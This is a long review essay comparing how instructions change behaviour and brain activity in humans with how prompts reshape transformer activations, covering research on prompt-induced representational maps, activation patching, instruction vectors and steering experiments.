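People neglect instructions for many reasons, so a cleaner approach is to give everyone the same instruction and vary whether they expect to carry it out. Brass, Liefooghe and colleagues (2017) argue from such evidence in *Following new task instructions* that knowing an instruction can be separated from doing what it requires.

In the behavioural experiments, people do a second task between receiving an instruction and carrying it out. Suppose the instruction is to press the left key for "cat" and the right key for "dog". Before people can do this, they see the same words in a task that uses the same keys, but they must respond only to the font. If the font requires the right key and the word is "cat", they respond more slowly or make more errors, although they have never pressed a key in response to the meaning of "cat". In *Powerful instructions*,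 Meiran, Liefooghe and de Houwer review such findings and conclude that a newly instructed task can become automatic without practice.

The effect appears when people prepare to carry out the instruction, but not when they only memorise it for a later test of recognition or recall. This suggests that the slowing is not just confusion between two sets of remembered rules, without any tendency to press a key, because rules that were only memorised should cause that confusion too.

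In the terms used here, preparing to carry out an instruction changes a response map. The same word now pushes the person towards a key, even in a task where that doesn't help. Only remembering the instruction doesn't change the word's effect on the response, at least as far as these experiments can detect.

Muhle-Karbe, Duncan and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Coding for Instruction-Based Task Sets in Human Frontoparietal and Visual Cortex*, looked for the difference in the brain. They analysed scans of 23 people, who saw a screen with two new faces or two new houses for two seconds. The screen assigned one picture to the index fingers and the other to the middle fingers. After a blank delay of about two and a half seconds on average, the next step depended on the type of block:

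- When people had to implement the instruction, one of the pictures appeared and they pressed with the assigned fingers.
- When they had to memorise it, a second screen appeared and they judged whether it showed the same assignment.

Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The researchers then trained a classifier to tell from patterns of brain activity whether an instruction had involved faces or houses. They applied it to frontal and parietal regions and to visual regions that specialise in faces or places. While the instruction was on the screen, the classifier was right 68 per cent of the time in both conditions. During the delay, it was right 56 per cent of the time when people were preparing to act, but only 50 per cent, which is chance, when they were memorising. A search of the whole brain still found information about the memorised instructions in other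 visual and parietal areas.

In the specialised visual regions, people with more distinct patterns during the delay also responded faster, with a correlation of −0.44 between classification accuracy and response time. The memory condition showed no such relation. The frontal and parietal regions showed none in either condition, which weakens the idea that they hold the program that drives the response. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues suggest that these regions might contribute indirectly, by preparing the visual regions while people read the instruction, but the evidence for this was only marginally significant.

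The scans provide weaker evidence about rules than the behaviour does. The classifier distinguished faces from houses but did not measure which picture went with which fingers. The font task comes closer to measuring such a mapping. The classifier's results might also simply reflect that someone about to respond to a single face was picturing faces more vividly than someone about to check a screen of pictures and words.

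### One state at two strengths

Readiness to act on an instruction might be a different state from memory for it, or the same state at a higher strength. Muhle-Karbe and colleagues call these possibilities transformation and amplification. In transformation, the brain converts a description of the rule into a direct link between a stimulus and an action, while in amplification it holds the original description more firmly. They proposed telling the two apart by comparing brain activity during the instruction with activity during the delay. Activity should change more between these periods when people prepare than when they memorise if preparation transforms the instruction, and less if it only amplifies it.

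Behaviour alone is weak evidence here, because a gradual change in the strength of a task signal can abruptly change what someone does. In the Stroop model's worked example, the same signal determines the answer at full strength but not at half strength. An observer who saw only the answers might conclude that the network knew the instruction in one state and was ready to execute it in the other, even though only the signal's strength differed. Goal neglect and the failure of memorised rules to affect behaviour could both arise this way.

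Meiran and colleagues report that new instructions have smaller automatic effects in young adults with higher intellectual ability, and that these effects also shrink from childhood to young adulthood. Goal neglect is likewise less common in people with higher fluid intelligence. Together, these findings are harder to explain by how strongly people hold an instruction. If people with lower scores simply held instructions more weakly, they should neglect rules more often but show smaller automatic effects. Instead, they seem to have more trouble both applying a rule when it is needed and keeping it out of tasks where it is irrelevant. That looks more like difficulty linking a rule to the right occasion. The comparison is indirect, though, because the two findings come from different tasks, and more able people may also be better at suppressing an unwanted response.

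A more direct test would vary how well people remember an instruction they never expect to carry out. If readiness is only a stronger form of memory, enough rehearsal should make "cat" interfere with judgements about its font. If readiness requires a new link between the word and the key, the interference would not appear even if people knew the rule perfectly.

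## How a prompt moves a transformer's internal activations

Brain scans and reaction times give only indirect evidence of what an instruction changes in a person. With an open language model, researchers can record every number in the internal state, change the instruction and record the state again. Cheng and Kriegeskorte did this with three language models (OPT-2.7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B) and three models that also accept images (BLIP-2, LLaVA-OneVision and Qwen3-VL). They gave each model the same 1,000 to 1,920 texts or images under different prompts. The inputs for the language models were stories, passages in various writing styles and sentences containing numbers. The inputs for the other three models were photographs and pictures in the styles of famous artists. For some photographs, one prompt asked whether there were people in the image and another asked how many.

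At the last input token, where the model begins its answer, the difference between the states under two prompts grew with depth. Its squared size was 0.01% to 1% of the state's own squared size in early layers and 10% to roughly 100% in the top layers. In the top layers, stimuli that shared an emotion, a style or a number of people also formed tighter groups when the prompt asked about that feature, so the prompts had done more than relocate the state.

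### Five maps between two prompts

To find out how much more, Cheng and Kriegeskorte looked for a map that turns the states under one prompt into the states under the other. Imagine the first set of states as dots on a transparent sheet, which has to be laid over the dots for the second prompt. They fitted five maps, each of which allows everything the previous one does and something extra:

| Map | What it can do to the sheet | Formula |
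|---|---|---|
| Translation | Slide it without turning it | x + d |
| Rotation with uniform scaling | Also turn it or flip it over, and enlarge or shrink all of it equally | b + c(x − a)Q |
| Axis-wise scaling | After turning it, stretch or squeeze each axis by a different factor | b + (x − a)QD |
| Affine | Stretch it along any direction and slant it, so that a square becomes a parallelogram | b + (x − a)M |
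| Nonlinear | Bend it, so that straight lines curve | b + g(x − a) |

Here a and b are the average states under the two prompts, and d is their difference. Q is a rotation or reflection, c is a single positive number, D scales each axis by its own factor, and M can be any matrix. The function g is a neural network with one hidden layer of 512 units.

The same map has to work for every stimulus. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted each map to four fifths of the stimuli and tested it on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every stimulus had served as a test. They then calculated

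share explained = 1 − (squared distance left after the map) / (squared distance before the map)

with both distances summed over the test stimuli. A complex map can score worse than a simple one on this test if it has learned accidental features of the stimuli it was fitted to.

Translation explained the largest share of the change. The affine map added the next most, followed by rotation with uniform scaling, while axis-wise scaling and the nonlinear map added little. This order was the same for all six kinds of prompt pair, including pairs of yes/no questions and pairs with one irrelevant prompt, such as "What is the capital of France?"

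### What the explained share can hide

The result might suggest that prompting is mostly relocation, but the measure gives a shared displacement a great deal of weight. Suppose the states of four stories have three coordinates:

| Story | Under the topic question | Under the emotion question |
|---|---|---|
| Cheerful, about a career | (2, 1, 0) | (1, 2, 6) |
| Bleak, about a career | (2, −1, 0) | (1, −2, 6) |
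| Cheerful, about travel | (−2, 1, 0) | (−1, 2, 6) |
| Bleak, about travel | (−2, −1, 0) | (−1, −2, 6) |

Each state moves by a squared distance of 1 + 1 + 36 = 38. Translation accounts for 36 of this, or 95 per cent. The remaining 5 per cent accounts for all of the regrouping by emotion, which moves the two career stories from 2 apart to 4 apart and the two cheerful stories from 4 apart to 2 apart.

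In this example, changing a bleak story to a cheerful one moves the state by 2 under the topic question and by 4 under the emotion question. The instruction has changed how the state at the last token responds to the story, so it has rerouted the computation between them. The same reasoning applies to the real models. If an affine map fits, multiplying the difference between two stories' states under one prompt by M gives the difference under the other. Pure relocation would require M to leave every such difference unchanged.

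A trained network can show the same mismatch between variance and importance. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that learned to classify inputs by two features, one simple and one complex. It classified new inputs perfectly by both features, but in the layer just before the answer, the simple feature accounted for over 50 per cent of the variance and the complex one for only about 5 per cent. This imbalance also distorts comparisons based on distances between states, so it can also affect the measures of regrouping.

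Axis-wise scaling could fit poorly even if a prompt only strengthened one feature and weakened another, because the features may not line up with the axes. In the four-story example, halving the first axis and doubling the second would reproduce the new distances exactly. But if topic and emotion lay along diagonals, the same change would require an affine map. A state in Llama 3 8B has 4,096 axes, and a feature such as emotion is probably spread over many of them. Cheng and Kriegeskorte interpret the gain from affine maps as evidence that the prompt mixes dimensions, but such a prompt could produce the same gain.

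### Replacing the state at one layer

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested whether the model uses what the map captures, since a good fit does not show this. They ran each model under the first prompt, stopped at one layer, and replaced the state at the last token with its mapped version. The model then continued through the remaining layers and wrote an answer. They checked the answers against keyword lists to see whether each one addressed the second prompt's question and whether it was correct. For comparison, they also inserted the actual state from the second prompt.

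Translation alone moved many answers towards the second prompt, and each more complex map moved them further. The affine map was the simplest to come close to reproducing the second prompt's grouping of the stimuli, and it also improved behaviour. The nonlinear map did best, but it improved on the affine map by less than the affine map improved on axis-wise scaling.

Some of LLaVA-OneVision's answers illustrate the differences. The model received the question "Are there people in this image?", and the replacement at layer 22 of 28 was meant to make it count them:

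| No replacement | Translation | Rotation with uniform scaling | Affine | Actual state from the counting prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | two | two | two | two |
| no | no | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| yes | five | five | five | five |
| yes | two | two | 10 | 10 |

Translation worked less well when the original question was unrelated to the image. With "What is 2+2?", the translated state produced "two" for six of seven images, including one with no people and one with five. Translation made the model answer with a number, but usually the wrong one. For the first five images, rotation with uniform scaling gave the same numbers as the actual state from the counting prompt. In Qwen3-VL's published examples, the model still said that there were people in the image after translation, while the affine map usually made it count them.

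Rotation with uniform scaling improved behaviour even though it preserves the relative distances between stimuli. This is possible because later layers depend on the state's position along fixed directions. For example, if a later unit receives only the first coordinate, rotating the state by 90 degrees can change its input from topic to emotion without changing any distances. Matching the distances is therefore not the only way to recover the behaviour.

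The affine map's success is harder to interpret. If the story's emotion can be computed as a weighted sum of the state's numbers under the topic prompt, the map can extract the emotion and write it where the later layers read it. The map may then do work that the model's attention heads and feed-forward layers would normally do. The experiment shows that the later layers can use the altered state, but not that the model applies an affine map when it reads a prompt, since the model never converts one prompt's state into another's.

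### How a uniform shift can change the answer

A translation, which adds the same displacement whatever the stimulus, can change a model's answer without changing how anything in the network responds to the stimulus. A language model scores every possible next token and, in the simplest setting, picks the highest. Suppose that for an image of two people, the model scores "yes" at 5, "two" at 1 and "five" at 0, and that for an image of five people, it scores "yes" at 5, "two" at 0 and "five" at 1. It answers "yes" to both. A translation that adds 6 to the scores of both number words changes the answers to "two" for the first image and "five" for the second. The answers now depend on the number of people only because the scores of the number words already did.

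Shifts at the end of a network can work similarly. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) added a trained vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that it made particular tokens more likely. Placing the most affected token at the start of the answer reproduced a substantial part of the vector's accuracy gain.

The same kind of shift at an earlier layer can also reroute later computation, through its effect on feed-forward units or attention heads. Luo and colleagues found that the stronger the added vector, the more often attention moved away from the tokens that had mattered most. Cheng and Kriegeskorte replaced the state only at the last token, so the shift could have led later heads to attend to different parts of the image or story. Their measurements can't distinguish this from a simple change in the scores. Telling them apart would require comparing the later layers' response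 maps with and without the shift.

### Differences between layers and models

Translation dominated in early layers and remained important throughout. The more complex maps added most in the middle and later layers, and their contribution generally peaked near the end. Early layers may therefore mark which question the model has received, and later layers may then regroup the stimuli accordingly. The order could also partly reflect Cheng and Kriegeskorte's choice to measure at the last token, which has had few chances to collect information about the stimulus in the early layers.

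Among the language models, OPT-2.7B relied less on translation in early layers than Llama 3 and Qwen3 did, and more on rotation, scaling and nonlinear changes. Cheng and Kriegeskorte suggest that the two newer models may use a more compact code for the instruction. But OPT is also smaller, was not trained to follow instructions, and received prompts in a plain question-and-answer format rather than the usual chat format used for the other two. Any of these differences could explain the result.

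Of the models that accept images, BLIP-2 depended most on translation in late layers. Its language component is OPT-2.7B, so how a model takes in a stimulus may matter as much as the network that then processes it.

Switching from one yes/no question to another also generally required more rotation and affine change than switching between open questions, although OPT again differed from the other language models in rotation.

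### Whether every stimulus moves the same way

A displacement can look more uniform than it is when it is tested only on similar stimuli. Cheng and Kriegeskorte fitted maps for Llama 3 to short emotional stories and applied them to passages in different writing styles, where translation explained much less of the change in deeper layers. Maps transferred better from the passages to the stories than the other way around. Rewording the emotion question changed Llama 3's maps little except in the earliest layers, so the maps depended more on what the prompt asked than on its exact words.

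In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about 1,000 words in a neutral sentence and in sentences that drew attention to one aspect of the word, such as "Thinking of the feelings and associations evoked by" the word. They recorded the internal state at the word in 23 models that had not been trained to follow instructions. The direction and size of the shift between sentences varied from word to word. Abstract words differed more from the average direction than concrete ones, and words with many close neighbours in meaning shifted less. The similarities among one model's shifts could be used to partly predict the shifts of other words in a different model, so what remains after subtracting the average shift is not just noise.

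This result is compatible with Cheng and Kriegeskorte's, though the two seem to conflict. The spread that Hu and colleagues report means that a typical displacement pointed about 38 to 50 degrees away from the average direction. If all displacements were equally long and at such an angle, a single shared shift would account for about 42 to 63 per cent of the squared change (the square of the angle's cosine). A shared shift can therefore be the largest single component while a third or more of the change differs from word to word.

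For some concepts, rotation describes the change better than a shift does. *The Representational Geometry of Number* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared the internal states for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about counting, arithmetic, order and other tasks. The arrangements matched closely after being shifted, rotated and scaled, with an average mismatch of 0.010, compared with at least 0.077 when the researchers shuffled the numbers. Yet in Qwen2.5-Math, the main directions of variation in one task typically accounted for less than a fifth of the variation in another. The numbers kept their relations to one another while the directions encoding them changed, which a shift alone can't produce.

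### Instructions compared with examples

Users can also convey a task by showing the model examples, which are several sentences labeled with the correct category, followed by a new sentence. In *The Geometry of Prompting*, Kirsanov, Chou and colleagues (2025) compared examples with written instructions by having Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B classify sentences by sentiment, topic or intent. They recorded the internal state at the last token and the average state over the tokens of the sentence being classified.

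Manifold capacity measures how easily a linear boundary can separate categories. It is the number of categories divided by the number of dimensions needed to separate one category from the rest, so a higher capacity means easier separation. In Llama, the instruction had little effect on the sentence's tokens but made the categories easier to separate at the last token, from about layer 8 onwards. Examples also reorganised the sentence's tokens in the early and middle layers.

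With five or fewer examples, the model was less accurate than with an instruction, even though the categories were easier to separate at the last token. Accuracy ranged from below 10 per cent to about 60 per cent depending on which five examples the model received, while capacity hardly changed. Kirsanov and colleagues attribute these failures to the final step, which turns the model's internal state into a word.

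In their most striking case, the examples had systematically swapped labels, such as "Anger" for joyful sentences. The categories remained about as easy to separate in the model's internal states as with the correct labels, but the model did not learn the new labelling. It was also inaccurate by the original labels, so the old associations had interfered with the new rule without fully replacing it. A map of the internal states would have shown well-organised categories but not this failure.

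The weak effect of instructions on the sentence's own tokens may help explain a negative result from older models. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, put relevant questions, irrelevant questions or random words before texts and trained classifiers on the states of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Relevant prompts did not consistently help the classifiers, and random words sometimes did. But the study mostly averaged the states over all tokens, which could dilute a change in the final tokens. The models were also small and were not trained to follow instructions.

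*Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) reports that the geometric effect of context depends on the task. In Gemma 2 models, the path of the state from token to token became straighter in ordinary text and in structured grid tasks, but not consistently when the model learned from a few examples. So no single geometric change is a general sign that a model has adapted to its context.

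In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) asked whether an instruction and a set of examples for the same task produce the same internal representation. They used about 50 simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each kind of prompt, they found the 20 attention heads that contributed most to correct answers, added up those heads' average outputs for a task, and inserted the resulting vector into a run without the prompt. Both kinds of vector improved performance. With vectors from instructions, the best models' accuracy rose from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent.

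The two sets of 20 heads shared only seven heads in Llama 3.2 3B and four in Llama 3.1 8B. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, but for some models doubling a single vector worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from the larger size of the addition. Davidson and colleagues also combined heads chosen for one kind of prompt with activity recorded under the other. Heads chosen for instructions, combined with activity from examples, were generally more useful than heads chosen for examples combined with activity from instructions. The contribution of instructions was spread more thinly across heads, so comparing only the top 20 may understate how much the two mechanisms share.

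### When and where the task appears

All of these vectors and Cheng and Kriegeskorte's maps summarise a task at one place in the text. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, tested whether states at other places also contain a usable representation of the task. They gave Gemma 3 models a series of questions and answers, took the state at a particular token, and inserted it into a run without examples. If the model then performed the task, the state contained a transferable representation of it.

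For most tasks, only the state from the colon just before the answer restored the model's performance. States from the other formatting tokens restored almost none of it, although a simple classifier could identify the task from nearly all of them. The model therefore carried information about the task in states that could not by themselves make it perform the task.

Even the state at the colon was sometimes not enough. On two tasks that required counting colours or fruits in a list, using that state recovered less than half of the accuracy that examples gave. When the examples called for a different operation on each of several words, the state supported only the first operation. Representations of the later operations formed at the commas between the answers, but these did not fully restore performance on their own either. Li and colleagues conclude that complicated tasks depend on information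 spread over several tokens. They studied examples, not written instructions, which may behave differently. But if an instruction asks for several things in turn, the state at the prompt's last token may show only how the model will begin.

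## What changes when researchers edit or trace an instruction inside a transformer

The maps in the previous section show where a model's internal state goes when the prompt changes. To find out whether an instruction also changes how later parts of the model respond, researchers have to alter that state and observe the effect. Most use activation patching, in which they run a model on two prompts, copy part of the internal state from one run into the other, and let the model finish. If the answer changes, the copied part carried information that affected it. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) and Todd and colleagues (2024) used interventions of this kind to show that a single vector taken from a prompt with examples of a task (a "task vector" or "function vector") can make a model perform that task without the examples.

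### The layers where an instruction takes effect

Pola and Balasubramanian (2025), in *Where does an LLM begin computing an instruction?*, used pairs of prompts that differ in one word of the instruction. In one pair, both prompts list "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", but one asks for the glyph and the other asks for the fruit. Other pairs ask who wanted to go to a certain place, or for the first or last letter of a word. The researchers copied, or "patched", the state at the instruction word from one run into the other, one layer at a time, in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and counted how often the answer switched.

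Copying the instruction word's state in early layers usually switched the answer. At a certain depth, which the researchers call the onset, the switch rate fell towards zero. After that, the answer no longer depended on the instruction word's state, presumably because other tokens' states already contained the relevant information. In the 8-billion-parameter model, copying the state of the prompt's final token had almost no effect before the onset and a growing effect afterwards, though it never switched as many answers as copying the instruction word's state had.

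Pola and Balasubramanian interpret the onset as the point where the model stops reading the instruction and starts carrying it out. Their data support only the narrower conclusion that the information has left the instruction word by then. It could still pass between tokens for several layers before it affects how the model treats the content. In two-step tasks, such as finding a value and then giving its first letter, the onset came at about the same depth, which is consistent with both interpretations. The onset is also less sharp than the name suggests, because the researchers fitted a single step to each curve, which would produce an onset layer even if the decline were gradual.

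### Instruction vectors

Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues (2026), in *Patches of Nonlinearity*, looked for the instruction at its last token. They used OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, which are available in versions from before and after training to follow instructions. Some of the tasks came in pairs with the same input. In one pair, the instructions asked for an adjective's comparative or its antonym. In another, they asked for an animal's colour or whether it can fly.

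Bigoulaeva and colleagues ran a model on an instruction followed by an adjective and saved the state at the instruction's last token, usually a full stop. They then ran the adjective with only a filler token before it and replaced the filler's state with the saved one, which they call an instruction vector. The right answer rose in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, even though this second run contained no instruction. The saved state cannot depend on the adjective, because the model computes it before reaching that word.

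This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that a usable representation of a task usually appears only just before the answer. But Li and colleagues gave their models examples instead of instructions and required them to perform the task, whereas Bigoulaeva and colleagues counted any improvement in the answer's rank.

Replacing the filler's state at two layers at once usually helped more than the two separate replacements added together:

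effect(i and j) ≥ effect(i) + effect(j)

When a 1-billion-parameter model was asked whether an animal can fly, layers 3 and 7 worked well together but did much less alone. On average, layers did more together than alone for every model and task.

The scoring could produce part of this effect, but not all of it. The main measure was the reciprocal of the answer's rank, which is 0.01 for rank 100, 0.1 for rank 10 and 1 for rank 1. If one replacement lifts the answer from rank 100 to rank 10 and a second lifts it to rank 1, the gain is 0.09 for the first and 0.99 for both together, even if each raised the answer's underlying score by the same amount. But the group found the same pattern in the underlying scores.

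The filler token's isolation may matter more. A state saved at layer 3 passes through the next layers without access to the rest of the instruction, so it drifts from how it would normally develop. A second replacement at layer 7 corrects it. If the researchers replace only the state at layer 7, attention heads in layers 3 to 6 have nothing useful to copy. An adjective that needs information from both stretches of the network would then get the full benefit only from both replacements. This is a real interaction between layers, and it supports the group's warning that testing one component at a time can understate that component's importance. But the interaction does not require each layer's vector to have a special role.

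Bigoulaeva and colleagues also wrote 200 rewordings of each instruction and trained a linear classifier to identify the task from the instruction vector. Its accuracy was above 98 per cent, even for models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. The vectors therefore differ by task, but this doesn't show that later layers use the difference. Rewordings of one instruction also tend to share vocabulary, so the classifier may have needed little more than the shared words to identify the task.

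### Tracing paths from the instruction to the answer

The group's main claim is that instruction vectors act as "circuit selectors". On this account, the early layers build the vector in much the same way for every task, and the vector then determines which attention heads process the rest of the prompt. Because replacing components one at a time could mislead, the group developed a method that involves no replacement:

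1. Run the model on a prompt and hold its nonlinear parts, such as the attention shares, at the values they take there.
2. Treat the model as a sum of linear paths. A path starts at one token. At each layer it either stays there or moves through an attention head to a later token, until it reaches the end of the prompt.
3. Keep only the strongest links, because the number of paths is far too large to check. For each head and token, this means the link to the token that receives the most attention or, in a second setting, the top two.
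4. Count a path if it would, by itself, place the right answer among the 100 highest-ranked tokens.

In most tasks, more of these paths started at the end of the instruction than at any other token. In the instruction about flying, most paths started at the first full stop instead, because the question is already complete there and the second sentence only tells the model to print "yes" or "no".

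For each task, the group then recorded how often each attention head lay on a successful path from the end of the instruction. In plots for a few tasks, the active heads looked nearly identical in the first layers and differed later, as the claim predicts.

The similarity scores that accompany these plots compare the two tracing settings (one link per head or two) on the same task, so they measure how stable the method is, not how much the active heads differ between tasks. The overlap between sets of active heads was 0.81 to 0.91 in the first two layers, 0.18 to 0.27 in layers 4 and 5, and 0.24 to 0.48 in the last two. The low scores are a reason for caution, because allowing a second link changes most of the list of active heads in the later layers, where the circuits for different tasks supposedly diverge.

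The tracing also covers only the 1-billion-parameter models, because larger ones needed too much memory. The method does not alter anything, so it can show that different heads are active after different instructions but not that the instruction vector selected them. Showing that would require changing the vector while keeping the text the same, and finding that the later heads behaved differently.

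### The same facts under two instructions

Mohapatra and Bassett first measured what a written instruction changes, then carried out an experiment of this kind. Their prompts state whether each of three arrows (A→B, B→C and A→C) is present. They pair the same facts with two different instructions. One asks whether A→B and B→C are both present, forming a path, and the other asks about the direct arrow A→C.

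They studied five models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B, Llama-3.1-8B and two Falcon-H1 models. In each model they picked three attention heads at increasing depth, called H1, H2 and H3, and a later place in the residual stream. They pushed one head's output both ways along a fixed direction and measured how far a later component j moved:

influence = (zⱼ⁺ − zⱼ⁻) / 2δ

Here zⱼ⁺ and zⱼ⁻ are the later component's positions after the two pushes, and δ is the size of each push, in this case two standard deviations. So influence is like a single entry of a response map.

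Changing the instruction changed the pattern of influence in all five models. In the smaller Falcon model, H1's influence on H3 rose from 0.011 to 0.024 when the question changed from the path to the direct arrow, and its influence on H2 went from −0.015 to 0.001. These slopes are very small, because a change of one standard deviation in H1 moves the later head by at most about a fortieth of a standard deviation. The relative pattern of influence among the three heads rotated by 31 degrees in Qwen but by less than 1 degree in Gemma, where mainly the strength of influence changed. Because Mohapatra and Bassett chose heads that contribute to the answer, their results may not be typical of other heads.

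The researchers got a clearer result from a more forceful intervention. They changed a fact inside the model by adding the difference between its internal states for "present" and "absent" at the tokens that state the fact. In Gemma, this moved the answer's score by 13 to 17 logits more when the instruction asked about that fact than when it didn't. (A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.) In Qwen, the difference was 36 to 52 logits. The same change earlier in the network therefore had very different effects on the answer depending on the instruction, which means the instruction rerouted the computation between the facts and the answer.

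To see where this difference arose, they left the altered fact in place and restored the original values of later states at tokens after the question. This removed about half of the difference in Gemma and nearly all of it in Qwen.

### A fixed displacement that switches the question

A new written instruction changes the state at many layers in ways that may depend on the facts, so these results cannot show whether relocation alone would be enough. To test this, Mohapatra and Bassett used prompts that ask about Fact 1 or Fact 2. They measured the difference in state between the two questions just before layer 12, at every token from the digit "1" or "2" to the end of the prompt, and averaged it over a set of reference prompts to get a displacement. Facts 1 and 2 were either both present or both absent in each reference prompt, so the two questions had the same answer and the displacement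 did not include a difference in answers. They then added the displacement, without enlarging it, to new prompts that asked about Fact 1, and subtracted it from prompts that asked about Fact 2.

After the edit, both models answered the question that was not written on all 512 prompts where the two questions have different answers. On another 512 prompts, where the answers agree, both models remained correct. Random displacements of the same size changed none of the 1,024 answers. In Gemma, the correct answer to the written question led the alternative by an average of 8.99 logits before the edit and trailed it by 8.97 afterward.

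The heads switched too. The following values are the average squared change in a head's output when a fact changes between absent and present, while the written question is about Fact 1:

| Model and head | Fact 1, before → after the edit | Fact 2, before → after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, H2 | 81.6 → 8.4 | 6.5 → 83.5 |
| Gemma, H3 | 16.4 → 0.1 | 0.2 → 16.7 |
| Qwen, H2 | 23.4 → 2.9 | 3.8 → 22.7 |
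| Qwen, H3 | 63.4 → 2.1 | 1.6 → 66.3 |

This is the most direct demonstration from language models that a displacement can reroute a computation. The edit is a relocation by construction. Because the facts come before the question, the edit could not have altered the states at the facts, where the model records them. It changed the information that later tokens took from those states, as in the two-channel network.

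The switch does not seem to depend on any one head. Restoring H2 or H3 to its unedited output reversed only 0.6 to 1.6 per cent of the shift in the answer's score. Across all 672 heads in Gemma and 1,600 in Qwen, most of those in the later layers shifted towards the other fact, although this count gives equal weight to heads that barely respond to either fact.

### Testing the response maps

The table shows that the routes from the facts to H2 and H3 changed. It leaves open whether the route from H2 to H3 changed as well, because H3 might respond to Fact 2 simply because H2 now passes on Fact 2. Mohapatra and Bassett therefore estimated a response map between the two heads:

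M = ½ (b₁a₁ᵀ / |a₁|² + b₂a₂ᵀ / |a₂|²)

The researchers pushed H2 along two directions, one associated with each fact. The vector a₁ is the difference in H2's output between the positive and negative pushes along the direction for Fact 1, and b₁ is the resulting difference in H3. The vectors a₂ and b₂ are the corresponding differences for Fact 2. For each prompt, the researchers obtained one map before the edit and one after it.

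To test the maps, they replaced H2's output with its output from a prompt in which one fact was different, and recorded how H3 changed. Multiplying M by the change in H2 gives a prediction of this. If the edit had left the route between the heads alone, the average of the two maps should predict H3 about as well as the map for the current condition. The mean squared errors were:

| Prediction | Gemma | Qwen |
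|---|---|---|
| H3 does not change | 0.0408 | 0.124 |
| Average of the two maps | 0.0161 | 0.105 |
| Map for the current condition | 0.0075 | 0.100 |

Using the matching map instead of the average reduced the error by 53.6 per cent in Gemma and 5.0 per cent in Qwen. In Gemma, the matching map accounts for about 82 per cent of H3's squared change, so we can be fairly confident that it describes the route and that the route changed. In Qwen, it accounts for only 19 per cent, compared with 15 per cent for the average. That difference is statistically reliable, but the matching map accounts for too little of the response to show reliably how the response changed.

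Part of the error may come from how the map combines the two pushes. If a₁ and a₂ are at right angles, then Ma₁ = b₁/2, so the map predicts only half of the response that the researchers measured for that push. The pushes may also fail to cover the ways H2 changes when a fact changes, or H3's response may be too nonlinear for any fixed matrix to predict. For Qwen, there is strong evidence that the displacement changed which fact the later heads respond to, but only weak evidence that it changed how H2 affects H3. The same test after additional training on graph tasks gave a similar contrast, with reductions of 50.9 and 2.2 per cent.

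The researchers also used each map to predict responses only for the prompt on which they had measured it. They have not yet tested whether a map from one prompt works for another, as it should if an instruction selects a stable route.

Facts can also change a route. Mohapatra and Bassett asked the models with additional training whether two arrows were both present. One arrow can affect the answer only if the other is present. Adding the second arrow, with the instruction unchanged, made the squared response in H3 to the same push at H2 1.40 times as large in Gemma and 1.53 times as large in Qwen. In Gemma, however, only one of the two arrows showed the effect after comparison with control pushes.

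### When an edit supplies only an answer

Steering can also produce the right answer without putting the model into the state a prompt would have produced. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) began with a case where they could tell the difference. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow a series of moves and write down its position after each one. The position includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. The researchers flipped this bit in the model's internal state at the token that recorded it, left the text unchanged, and checked what the model predicted after the next move.

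In two versions of the task, the model applied the move to the edited bit in 80 and 91 per cent of cases, compared with about 2 per cent after control edits. When the researchers changed the move, the prediction changed accordingly, so the edit had given the model a new value to compute from, not just a new answer.

They then examined function vectors in two ordinary tasks, putting verbs into the past tense with a Qwen model and translating English into Spanish with a Llama model. They started from prompts whose examples had shuffled answers, and tried to restore the right behaviour by changing the state of the final token at one layer. The results are percentages of the gain from copying in the states of a correct prompt at that layer and every later one:

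| Change at one layer | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the state from a correct prompt | 1.4% | −1.5% |
| Add the function vector at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Add the function vector at full strength | 54% | 82% |

At full strength, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the states for shuffled and correct prompts. They worked without recreating the state that a correct prompt produces at that layer. In Qwen, three other directions of the same length, including a vector for a different task, raised the score by 61 to 67 per cent of the reference gain. In Llama, only the vector for the right task worked.

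The onset experiments make the failure of the copied state less surprising, because changing the final token in early layers had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues intervened at the seventh and eighth blocks, where the final token may not yet have received the task. Later layers could also still draw on the shuffled examples, which the edit left in place. By contrast, Mohapatra and Bassett displaced every token from the instruction's digit onwards, and a displacement of natural size was enough. A relocation may have to reach all the tokens that carry the instruction before it can switch the computation as a prompt does.

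An edit can also mix tasks. In *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026), researchers replaced the task representation in a transformer's state with a chosen mixture of task vectors. The model's predictions moved towards those expected for the same mixture of tasks. In one experiment, the mismatch between actual and expected predictions fell from 0.23 to 0.06, but it stayed between 0.14 and 0.20 when the researchers matched the vectors to the wrong tasks.

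### One direction for the output language

The language of an answer is a convenient test for steering because success is easy to recognise. In *Perturbation Probing*, Liu, Li and Wu (2026) computed a direction by taking the difference between a model's output weights for some common Chinese and English words. Adding this direction to the last token's state at layer 20 of Qwen3-4B switched the answers from English to Chinese on 99.1 per cent of 580 prompts. The method worked in only three of the 19 models they tested and failed at every layer of Gemma-3-4B. They attribute many of the failures, including those in the Llama and Gemma models, to a lack of bilingual training.

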